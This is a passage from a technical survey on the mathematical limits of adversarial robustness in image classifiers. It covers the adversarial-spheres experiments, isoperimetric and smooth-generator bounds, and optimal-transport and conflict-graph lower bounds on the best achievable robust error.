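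Training can damage a perfect solution. In one run, the researchers started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in the correct range. Further training reduced the average loss on test points but greatly increased the worst loss, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The network can lower its training loss by becoming more confident on average inputs, even if it then gets rare inputs wrong.

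A network can also be extremely accurate even when it is too small to classify every point correctly. With 2,000 input dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, at least 1,000 of the coefficients must be zero, so the network misclassifies any outer-sphere point that lies entirely in the corresponding directions as inner. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

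Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, found the same problem in a simpler model, logistic regression on the squared coordinates. With 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions, the model had an error rate below 1 in 100,000 but assigned more than 99% confidence to the wrong label at some points on the spheres. Penalising large weights didn't help, but a large training set removed the errors.

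They also averaged the predictions of many models that fitted the data, weighting each by its Bayesian probability. After averaging, the highest confidence in a wrong label that the search could find fell to 56%. It fell further, to 34%, when the prior favoured nearly equal weights, as the symmetry of a sphere requires. Since 34% is below one half, the search no longer found any point that the averaged model mislabelled.

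### Trained networks compared with the bound

Gilmer and colleagues then compared the error sets of three kinds of network with the theoretical maximum. In 500 dimensions, they trained the quadratic network, the small ReLU network and a ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and more than 29 million parameters. They used training sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, or an unlimited supply of samples. At several points during training, they estimated the error rate on the inner sphere from 100,000 random samples and the mean distance to an error by running the search from 100 random points.

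For all three architectures and every training set size, the measured distances were close to the curve for a cap. So although the networks had very different boundaries, their errors were about as far from typical points as possible for any classifier with the same error rate.

The comparison has two weaknesses. As in the noise experiments, the search can overestimate the distance, making a network look closer to the maximum than it is. Some networks appeared slightly better than the maximum, which can only be measurement error. The comparison also leaves out the most accurate networks, because 100,000 samples can't measure error rates much below 1 in 100,000. The ReLU network that passed 20 million tests fell clearly short of the maximum, so the close match may not extend to very low error rates.

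*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the same task to test a method for making an existing classifier robust.

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* guarantees a chosen robust error only for perturbations smaller than those a cap-shaped error set would permit. The guarantee becomes weak when the chosen robust error is far above the original classifier's error rate.

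### The limit does not rule out a robust classifier

Like the general theorem for concentrated spaces, this one ties robustness to accuracy and places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, such as the rule that compares a point's length with 1.15. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues incorrectly describe the result as showing that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier". Gilmer and colleagues themselves stress that a large enough quadratic network becomes perfect with enough data. In their view, the theorem means that to explain why a model is vulnerable, one has to explain why it makes any errors.

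Several later papers argue that those errors come from the choice of model. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the true label doesn't change when the spheres rotate. If a model is built to ignore rotations, one training point from each sphere determines its answer everywhere on both spheres. Such a model makes no errors on the spheres, though it can still make them in the space between or beyond them. The argument is sound for this task, but it depends on knowing the symmetry in advance. The paper concedes that it is very difficult to define all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged.

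Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, proved that a method based on distances between training points also succeeds. In high dimensions, two inner points are almost always about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and an inner and an outer point about 1.64. The method links every pair of points closer than about 1.49, so the inner points form one large cluster and the outer points have no links. The method classifies a new point as inner if it links to this cluster.

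Perturbations of up to 0.0375 almost never change these links, so the resulting classifier is both accurate and robust. The share of points on which it fails shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, which is necessary for the errors to stay at a fixed distance.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, does badly because of the same distances. An outer point is usually closer to the inner training points, at 1.64, than to the other outer ones, at 1.84, so the classifier tends to label points on both spheres "inner".

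In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) describe the spheres in the original experiment as under-sampled. They emphasize codimension more, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the data. Each sphere has codimension 1, but real data may have far fewer dimensions than the input space. A classifier can then classify every real input correctly but misclassify many points that are near the data but not on it.

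*Distance Learner* (2022) tested this situation by placing low-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in spaces of up to 500 dimensions. Standard classifiers still had adversarial examples. The theorem's bound is loose on a sphere of few dimensions, so errors in the many directions leading away from the spheres are a more likely explanation than errors on the spheres themselves.

### Other radii and other kinds of error

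The distance between the spheres also affects what a network learns. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) used radii of 1 and 1.1. The trained ReLU network was accurate on fresh samples. But when the researchers moved the training points 0.1 straight outwards or inwards, onto the other sphere, the network mislabelled all of them. With an outer radius of 2, the network made no errors on fresh samples or moved training points.

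Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this failure to the network's output bias, a constant added to its final output. A ReLU network without any biases satisfies f(cx) = cf(x) for every positive c. Its output therefore has the same sign for x and 1.1x, so it gives both points the same label and can fit the training points only by memorising their directions.

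For infinitely wide networks, they derived an exact formula for what happens when a point x moves from radius r to radius r′. If the output bias has variance β² and the other biases are zero, the output at the new point x′ is

f(x′) = (r′/r)f(x) + β²(1 − r′/r)γ,

where γ depends on the training data but not on x. Suppose the network fits the training labels exactly, with an output of 1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one. For radii of 1 and 1.1, it labels all the moved points correctly only if β²γ exceeds 11. For radii of 1 and 2, β²γ has to exceed only 2, which helps to explain why the wider gap is easier to learn.

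Bachmann and colleagues found that either a larger output bias or a training set above a critical size removes the failure. They attribute the failure to an architecture that favours direction over length, on a task where only length matters. They doubt that the finding carries over to realistic data, where direction usually contains useful information. Their explanation concerns errors next to training points and doesn't weaken the theorem, which covers errors anywhere on the sphere, whatever their cause.

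A classifier can also fail by ignoring changes that alter the true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) studies a classifier on the spheres that ignores some of the coordinates and compares the length of the rest with a threshold. An adversary can keep the used coordinates of an inner point fixed and enlarge the ignored ones until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes its true label without changing the classifier's answer.

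If the classifier ignores 100 of the 500 coordinates, changing only those coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one. This typically takes a perturbation of about 0.50, compared with the shortest distance of 0.3 between the spheres. The true class changes but the prediction doesn't, so the result is an adversarial example under the error-region definition but not under the prediction-change definition.

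The best boundary also depends on the norm. Under Euclidean distance it is the sphere of radius 1.15, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the boundary with the largest ℓ∞ margin has a different shape. In 500 dimensions, their construction puts that boundary 0.033 from the inner sphere at the points where the inner sphere meets a coordinate axis, about a fifth of the spherical boundary's Euclidean margin of 0.15. A network trained to be as robust as possible to ℓ∞ perturbations would therefore be less robust to Euclidean ones, even if it classified every point on both spheres correctly.

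## Limits that hold for classifiers without errors

The limits from concentration of measure and from the concentric spheres vanish when a classifier makes no errors, but another argument covers perfect classifiers too. If the region a classifier assigns to one class fills at most half of a high-dimensional input space, nearly all of the region's volume lies close to its boundary. A class whose inputs are spread over much of the space can't fit into the small volume farther from the boundary, so an adversary can push most of its inputs across.

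### The theorem for the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, worked this out for inputs in the n-dimensional unit cube, such as images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem has two premises about a class:

- **Bounded density:** the density of the class distribution never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over a fraction v of the cube has density 1/v, so U is at least 1 and grows as the class shrinks.
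- **Limited region:** the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube's volume. At most one class can break this premise, because the predicted regions don't overlap.

Take a random input from such a class. The probability that the classifier mislabels it, or would mislabel it after some perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, is at least

1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the robust error on that class under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's output with the original input's label. The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, which its proof doesn't support. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected version used here.

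The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Applying Φ to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. The points outside the predicted region fill at least half the cube. The Gaussian inequality then implies that the points farther than ε from them fill at most a fraction Φ(−√(2π)ε) of the cube, which is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only these points are safe. If a class has density at most U, the probability that a point from that class is safe is at most U times this bound.

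Suppose the inputs are uniform over the cube, and an image is "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Each class fills half the cube, so U = 2, and the bound for ε = 1 is 98.6%. In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by a root-mean-square amount of 0.018, which is less than five steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The average of 3,072 independent values is rarely more than 0.018 from 0.5, so an adversary can change the perfect classifier's answer on more than 99.9% of images, which is even more than the bound requires.

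Every classifier has an overall robust error of at least 49.3% on this task, because at least one of its two predicted regions fills no more than half the cube. A classifier that always answers "dark" has a robust error of 50%.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the unit sphere, with U now measured relative to the uniform density. The probability is at least 1 − U√(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2), where ε is the distance along the surface. If the classes are two hemispheres in 3,072 dimensions, the bound is 97% for ε = 0.05.

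If an adversary may instead replace k pixel values with anything between 0 and 1, the bound for the cube becomes 1 − 2U exp(−k²/n). In the brightness task, replacing 130 of the 3,072 values is enough to change the assigned class for at least 98% of the inputs in a class that meets the premises. The result for the cube is much weaker under an ℓ∞ limit, and the theorem guarantees nothing for changes of 0.1 per value. A better proof could not give a strong guarantee for all tasks, because a change of 0.1 per value leaves most inputs safe when the class depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5.

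### How much of the cube a class has to fill

The brightness task meets the density premise easily, but a class can look widely spread and still have an enormous U. Suppose a class is uniform over a smaller cube of side s inside the unit cube. Its density is (1/s)ⁿ, which grows exponentially with the dimension. For n = 3,072, the theorem gives these distances:

| Side s | Density U | At least 99% of the class is mislabelled or vulnerable within | Root-mean-square change per value |
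|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.2 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 26.0 | 0.47 |

The last row is useless in practice, because changing each value by at most 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey. In high dimensions, the theorem gives a meaningful bound only when the root-mean-square change exceeds about √(ln(1/s)/π), and this threshold doesn't fall as n grows.

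Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated class volumes for three sets of photographs and synthetic images by fitting a box around each class. The largest box had the volume of a cube with sides of about 0.52. With that volume, the theorem would require changes of about 0.46 per value, whereas real attacks typically needed between 0.001 and 0.01. The volume estimates are rough because most of the images were altered copies of a much smaller number of originals. But 0.46 is more than 40 times what real attacks typically needed, so a moderate error in the volumes wouldn't explain the gap.

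If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, they occupy no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every pixel, which makes the density finite but can leave it too high to give a useful limit. For example, a single picture with uniform noise of ±0.05 on each of 3,072 values has a density of 10³⁰⁷². A useful limit still requires the surface itself to spread through much of the cube.

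A classifier might also avoid the theorem's limit by answering "don't know" over most of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the adversary could then push images into the "don't know" region, which still makes the classifier less useful.

### Enlarged digits

The bound seems to suggest that larger images are easier to attack, because the same ε means a smaller change per pixel. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits, which are 28 × 28 pixels. They enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b² without adding information.

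Enlarging the pictures provably leaves the task exactly as hard as before. If every classifier for the small pictures fails with probability at least p at perturbation size ε, then every classifier for the enlarged ones fails with probability at least p at size bε, and the converse also holds. Enlarging a picture also multiplies its length as a vector by b, so the relative size of the perturbation is unchanged.

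The proof converts a robust classifier for either picture size into one for the other. A classifier for small pictures can handle enlarged ones by first averaging each block, which shrinks the length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b. A classifier for enlarged pictures can handle small ones by first enlarging them, which makes any perturbation exactly b times as long.

Networks with ordinary training did not follow this rule and became far easier to fool as the pictures grew. The task hadn't changed, so the training was the cause. Adversarially trained networks tolerated perturbations about twice as large each time the picture's width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The scaling alone is weak evidence for that, because networks that always reached half the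 best possible robustness would show the same pattern.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST pictures enlarged to 56 × 56 with CIFAR-10. The two tasks have almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are highly correlated, which confines the class to a small region and makes U large, while photographs vary more. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure U for either dataset, and digits and photographs differ in many other ways.

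Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later trained networks on the same images at several resolutions. As the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool their most robust networks on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, depending on the dataset. By the averaging argument, larger images don't force this loss of robustness, so it seems to come from the networks. A classifier could average large images down to a lower resolution and use a network trained on such images, and averaging never increases the mean squared change.

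### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the density premise with an assumption about how images are generated. A generator g maps a standard Gaussian vector z in d dimensions, called the latent vector, to an image g(z). Many neural image generators work this way. The generator must be smooth. In the simplest case, this means that latent vectors a distance t apart give images at most Lt apart, for some constant L. The map from Gaussian vectors to the cube is an example, with L = 0.4.

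The proof carries each predicted region back to the latent space, where the Gaussian inequality applies. A short step across a boundary there becomes a small change to the image. If no predicted label has probability above one half, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length at most η is at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The result uses the prediction-change definition and requires no errors.

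The latent dimension d doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how large a perturbation is relative to the image. If L = 1 and images are typically as long as their latent vectors, about √d, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. A smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space therefore makes every classifier fragile, while one with few latent dimensions may not.

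More classes make the limit tighter. With equally likely labels, the median distance to a change of label is at most 0.67L for two classes, 0.36L for ten and 0.20L for a thousand.

For two equally likely classes, a classifier is most robust in latent space when its boundary in that space is flat. Fawzi and colleagues compare this with a checkerboard, where neighbouring unit cubes of the latent space have opposite labels. In 100 latent dimensions, a latent step of 0.05 changes the label of at least 99.4% of points on the checkerboard, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

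These perturbed images are all outputs of the generator. An adversary who can also use other images may succeed with smaller changes, but a classifier can limit this advantage by giving each input the label of the nearest generated image. The smallest successful perturbation is then at least half as long as the smallest successful one that produces another generated image.

The same method shows that two classifiers must share adversarial perturbations. If they disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, and neither gives any one label to more than a fraction ½ − δ of images, then the share of images with a single perturbation that changes both answers is at least the earlier bound minus 2δ. Two classifiers with 1% error each disagree on at most 2% of images, so for η = 3L at least 94% of images have a shared perturbation. This offers a partial explanation for why attacks often transfer between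 networks, though the perturbation an attacker finds for one network may not be among the shared ones.

To compare the bound with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows the perturbation length, as a fraction of the typical image length, that is enough to change the label of a quarter of images.

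| Dataset and network | Upper bound | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

When any perturbation is allowed, the bound is about 500 times the measured value for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 50 times for the adversarially trained one. Better networks might narrow this gap, but the bound may also be loose. In the latent space, where the bound does not depend on smoothness, it is only about two to six times the measured values. Much of the remaining gap comes from converting latent distance to image distance.

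That conversion is also uncertain. Fawzi and colleagues estimated smoothness by searching for the largest image change near each of 100 latent vectors. This search can miss the steepest directions, so the upper bounds in the table are estimates.

The limit extends to real data that the generator matches only approximately. If the two distributions differ by δ in Wasserstein distance (the average distance images must be moved to turn one distribution into the other), the limit on the mean perturbation rises by at most δ. For two equally likely classes, it becomes 0.80L + δ. This limit is useful only if δ is small compared with the perturbations of interest.

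### Generators and gaps between classes

A smooth generator has trouble producing classes with a gap between them. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved how steep it has to be. To produce an even mixture of two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, it needs

L ≥ σ exp(D²/(8σ²)).

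At D = 10σ, L is at least 268,000σ. In the earlier example of two standard Gaussian classes with centres 40 apart, L must exceed 10⁸⁶. The limit of Fawzi and colleagues then allows perturbations far longer than any distance in the data.

No finite L works if the classes are completely disconnected. Fawzi and colleagues also state their theorem for discontinuous generators, but that version doesn't cover perturbations shorter than the jump. Convincing generated photographs don't show that the premise holds. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models, which build an image in many steps, seem to reproduce separate clusters well. The network used at each step is fairly smooth, but the complete map from noise to image can still be very steep.

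A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) objected to its premise of a smooth generator. Halfway between the latent vectors of two people's faces, such a generator produces a plausible face that could belong to either person. A classifier that must label every such blend will have many inputs near a boundary, but the blends may not occur in real data. The reviewer concluded that the theorem measures overlap between classes and has little to do with why neural networks fail on well-separated classes.

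Fawzi and colleagues accept part of this conclusion. Their theorem covers any way of labelling images, including human judgement, so if small perturbations don't fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. They note that 100 latent dimensions cause no contradiction, because the resulting bounds on robustness are still large.

### When the new label is correct

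In the brightness task, the adversary turns a dark image into a slightly bright one, and the perfect classifier correctly labels it "bright". *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) calls vulnerability near the true class boundary "reasonable gullibility" and proposes a loss that doesn't penalise it.

The density premise makes this situation hard to avoid. Suppose two classes each have U = 10, so each occupies at least a tenth of the cube. At ε = 1.5, the theorem guarantees failure on at least 99.9% of any class whose predicted region fills at most half the cube. But the cube's isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 93% of the inputs in each class lie within 1.5 of a member of the other class. So for most inputs, the adversary can use a genuine example of the other class.

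When U is very large, there can still be a gap between the classes. The nearest member of the other class can then be up to about twice as far away as the perturbation the theorem guarantees, so the adversary may reach only the gap, where an image may have no clear true label.

Whether a correct new label counts as a failure depends on what the classifier is for. The perfect classifier's new label is the right answer if an operator wants to know what the altered image now shows, but the wrong one if someone has tampered with the image and the operator needs the label of the original.

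## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

The limits for concentrated, widely spread and smoothly generated classes are lower bounds on robust error, and the best classifier's error can be far higher. For a task with a known distribution, we can calculate the optimal robust error exactly by working out which inputs an adversary can make indistinguishable. This calculation uses the corrupted-instance definition and requires no assumptions about density, smoothness or ordinary errors.

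### A conflict graph with five examples

Two examples of different classes conflict if the adversary can move both to the same point. As in the earlier threshold task, any label for that point is wrong for one of them. If each perturbation has norm at most ε, the examples conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can then move both to their midpoint.

Suppose a task has five equally likely examples on a line, with red ones at positions 0, 6 and 15 and blue ones at 3 and 9. For ε = 2, a red and a blue example conflict if they are at most 4 apart. The conflict graph has one vertex for each example and an edge for each conflict. Its edges join 0 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 to 9. The red example at 15 has no edges.

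Every classifier makes at least one error on each edge, but if two edges share an example, one error may account for both. We therefore look for a matching, which is a set of edges with no example in common. The edges 0–3 and 6–9 form a matching, so every classifier gets at least two of the five examples wrong, a robust error of at least 40%. If we instead start with the edge 3–6, we can't add any other edge to the matching, and we get a weaker bound of 20%.

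A classifier can reach a robust error of 40% by giving up one example from every conflict. For instance, it can give up the red examples at 0 and 6 by answering "blue" below 12 and "red" above. Always answering "red" gives up the two blue examples and has the same robust error.

The best classifier's robust error equals the lower bound for every two-class task with finitely many examples. By the König–Egerváry theorem, if all of a graph's edges run between two groups of vertices, its largest matching has as many edges as there are vertices in the smallest set that touches every edge. Standard algorithms find both the matching and the vertex set quickly.

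Without an adversary, a classifier can label all five examples correctly. It can still do so against an adversary with any ε below 1.5. At ε = 1.5, the lowest possible robust error jumps from zero to 40%.

### Moving one class onto the other

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as cheaply as possible. A transport plan states how much mass goes from each starting point to each destination, and a cost function gives the price of each move. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, chose a cost function that describes the adversary. Moving mass between two inputs is free if the adversary can make them indistinguishable, and costs 1 per unit otherwise. They proved that if two classes are equally likely, and C is the lowest cost of moving one class distribution onto the other, then

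optimal robust error = (1 − C)/2.

If every move costs 1, a classifier can be perfectly robust. If every move is free, no classifier can do better than guessing.

To apply this to the five examples, we have to make the classes equally likely, so we give each red example probability 1/6 and each blue one 1/4. Each red example then carries a third of its class's mass. Moving the mass at 0 to 3 and the mass at 6 to 9 adds nothing to C, but moving the mass at 15 adds 1/3. C is therefore 1/3, and the optimal robust error is also 1/3. The classifier that switches at 12 achieves this error, while always answering "red" now has error 1/2.

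One half of the proof considers a red and a blue input that an arbitrary transport plan pairs. Any classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them if the move between them costs 0, but may be correct on both if it costs 1. The number of robustly correct inputs in a pair is therefore at most 1 plus the cost of the move. Averaged over the plan, the robust accuracies on the two classes add up to at most 1 plus the plan's cost, so the robust error is at least (1 − cost)/2.

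The other half uses Kantorovich duality, which can be pictured as a haulier who buys mass at every red input and sells it at every blue one. The haulier's markup can never exceed the direct cost of the move. By duality, the haulier's highest possible profit equals the lowest transport cost. Bhagoji and colleagues show that when every cost is 0 or 1, the most profitable prices can also all be 0 or 1. Such prices describe a classifier, with a purchase price of 0 marking each red input it classifies robustly and a selling price of 1 marking each blue one. The most profitable prices therefore give a classifier that reaches the bound.

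The theorem covers both finite and continuous distributions, and it allows rules for the adversary that can't be expressed as a distance, subject to mild regularity conditions. With no adversary, only mass that stays in place adds nothing to C, so C is the total variation distance between the classes and the formula becomes the classical one for the lowest ordinary error.

### Two Gaussian classes

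Suppose two equally likely classes follow Gaussian distributions with unit variance in every direction, and their centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 2 from it. The adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

An attack can move every input a distance ε towards the other class. The perturbed classes are still Gaussian, with centres at distance 2 − ε from the origin, so even the best classifier misclassifies a perturbed input with probability Φ(ε − 2). A classifier can use a flat boundary halfway between the original centres. An input's distance from that boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The adversary succeeds if this distance is below ε, which also happens with probability Φ(ε − 2). Since the attack and the classifier give the same value, neither can be improved.

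| ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal robust error | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

The result doesn't depend on the dimension. Above ε = 2, the lowest robust error stays at 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. The flat boundary's robust error keeps rising and reaches 84% at ε = 3, so the best classifier without an adversary need not be the best with one.

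For the earlier task with centres 40 apart, the formula gives a lowest robust error of Φ(ε − 20), which is about one in a billion at ε = 14. A classifier with 1% error on each class is far less robust than the optimum, because half its inputs lie within 2.33 of an error.

With other norms, the adversary shifts the centre μ of each class by whichever permitted vector brings it closest to the origin. If the remaining length is r, the optimum is Φ(−r). For an ℓ∞ adversary, who can change every coordinate by up to ε,

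r² = Σ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)².

For example, let μ have one coordinate of 1.5 and 175 coordinates of 0.1, so that its length is again 2. At ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ adversary erases all 175 small differences between the classes and leaves r = 1.4, so the lowest possible robust error is 8.1%. Against a Euclidean adversary with the same ε, it is only 2.9%. The classifier that is best without an adversary has a robust error of 14.7% against the ℓ∞ adversary because it uses all 176 coordinates, whereas the most robust classifier uses only the first.

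All these results assume that the classifier's designer knows μ, but Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case in which a learner has to estimate it. Suppose that in 3,072 dimensions each coordinate of μ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/768, which again makes μ about 2 long. After 768 examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is only about 1.41 long. At a Euclidean ε of 1, their formula gives a lowest expected robust error of about 34%. The task accounts for 15.9 percentage points of this and the shortage of data for the rest.

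### Bounds from partial knowledge of the classes

Few class distributions are simple enough for an exact solution. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* derives lower bounds on robust error from less detailed facts about the classes. Its formulas pair inputs that are at most ε apart. The versions below use 2ε, which gives a stronger bound in any space where every two points have a midpoint.

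One bound uses the tails of the class distributions. Suppose at most a fraction τ(t) of each class lies farther than t from that class's centre, and the two centres are D apart. The adversary can make any two inputs identical if each is within ε − D/2 of its own class's centre, so the optimal robust error is at least ½ − τ(ε − D/2).

Another lower bound uses the Wasserstein distance W between the classes, which is the average distance mass travels when one class is optimally transported onto the other. By Markov's inequality, at most a share W/(2ε) of the mass travels farther than 2ε, so the optimal robust error is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). If W is finite, the optimal robust error therefore approaches 50% as ε grows.

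These bounds can be very weak. For the Gaussian classes with centres at distance 2 from the origin, W is 4, so the Wasserstein bound is zero until ε reaches 2, where the lowest possible robust error is already 50%. The tail bound is worse in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input is about 55 from its class centre, so the tail bound is uninformative until ε is about 57.

The same paper also writes the transport cost C in terms of neighbourhoods. For equally likely classes, C is the largest value of P(U) − Q(U₂ε), where P and Q are the class distributions, U is any closed set, and U₂ε is its 2ε-neighbourhood. In the task with five examples, the set containing only the red example at 15 gives the largest value. That example has a third of the red mass and no blue example within 4, so C is again 1/3.

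An optimal attack doesn't depend on the classifier, and in the Gaussian task it moves all the inputs of a class by the same vector. The paper relates such attacks to universal perturbations, single changes that make an image classifier mislabel many pictures. It also recommends ordinary training on data perturbed in advance by the optimal attack, instead of adversarial training, which computes new attacks as the network changes. This advice is risky, because a classifier that is optimal on one fixed set of perturbed inputs may still fail on other permitted perturbations.

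### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the lowest robust error can depend on more than which pairs of examples the adversary can move to the same point. Suppose three equally likely examples of different classes are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. At ε = 1, the adversary can move any two of them to the same point. Moving all three to the same point requires ε to be about 1.155, the distance from each corner to the centre of the triangle.

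Between these values, a classifier that gives each input a fixed label can be robustly correct on only one example, so its robust error is 67%. A randomised classifier can reduce the robust error on each example to 50% by choosing between two examples' labels with equal probability wherever those examples can be perturbed to the same input. This works only if the adversary must choose the perturbation before the random choice is made. Once all three examples can be perturbed to the centre, randomising no longer helps, and the lowest robust error is 67%. With two classes, randomising never reduces the lowest robust error.

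Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, handle these larger conflicts with a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two vertices. A set of examples from different classes forms a hyperedge if the adversary can move all of them to the same point. Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the probability that a randomised classifier labels it correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. The highest possible robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

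maximise Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the examples in each hyperedge.

The constraints are necessary because the label probabilities at the shared point can't add up to more than 1. Dai and colleagues prove that they are also sufficient by constructing a classifier for every solution that satisfies them. The optimal robust error for randomised classifiers is 1 minus the maximum under these constraints. This value is also a lower bound on the robust error of classifiers with fixed labels. Finding the exact optimum for fixed labels is NP-hard with three or more classes, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

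Even the linear program can be too large to solve. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, using only conflicts between two examples took about three minutes, adding triples took almost three hours, and adding sets of four did not finish within a day. Leaving out the larger sets can only make the computed optimum too low, so the result is still a lower bound. At small ε, leaving them out made little difference. At ε = 3, including 3 million triples and 10 million sets of four did not change the result. Dai and colleagues also calculated an upper bound from large sets of examples that have no conflicts with one another, and at small ε it nearly met the lower bound.

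García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extended the transport theorem to any number of classes in 2023. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* restates their result in a form that also covers continuous distributions. The adversary moves each input from every class by at most ε, and the classifier does best by predicting the class that now has the most mass at each point. The sum of these largest masses over all points is the classifier's accuracy, so the adversary makes the classes overlap to minimize this sum. The optimal robust error is 1 minus the minimum. The corresponding transport problem moves one input from every class to a common point at once. It is called multimarginal because it involves more than two distributions.

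### Optima for cross-entropy and other losses

Most training methods minimise the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of errors. This loss is −ln q for an input whose correct label receives probability q. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, found its lowest possible value for two classes. The constraints from the conflict graph stay the same, but the quantity to optimise is now the average of −ln q_v. For the five equally likely examples at ε = 2, the solution gives probability one half to the correct label of each of the four conflicting examples, and the average loss is 0.8 ln 2, or about 0.55.

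*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends this to any number of classes and to a broad range of convex losses. One family of losses is (1 − q^(1−a))/(1 − a), where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. At a = 0 the loss is the probability of an error, and as a approaches 1 it becomes the cross-entropy. The loss grows with a for every q, so the optimal robust error is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy. This bound can be loose. If the adversary can make three equally likely classes indistinguishable, the optimal robust error is 0.67, while the lowest cross-entropy is ln 3, or 1.10.

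The paper tested the method on 200 MNIST pictures of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The optimum rose gradually with ε under Euclidean distance, but in steps under the ℓ∞ norm, because the distances between pictures cluster around a few values. For large ℓ∞ perturbations, the solver didn't converge for cross-entropy within the iteration limit. A loss with a = 0.75 can still give a better bound at those sizes than the optimal robust error does.

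### Computed optima for image datasets

To apply the theorem to images, researchers treat a set of training images as if it were the whole distribution, with each image equally likely. They build the conflict graph from the distances between images. The following results use pixel values between 0 and 1.

The first calculations by Bhagoji and colleagues covered three pairs of classes, with 2,000 pictures from each class. The pairs were the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the lowest possible robust error was zero at almost every perturbation size they tried. It reached 50% at ε = 0.5, where the adversary can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

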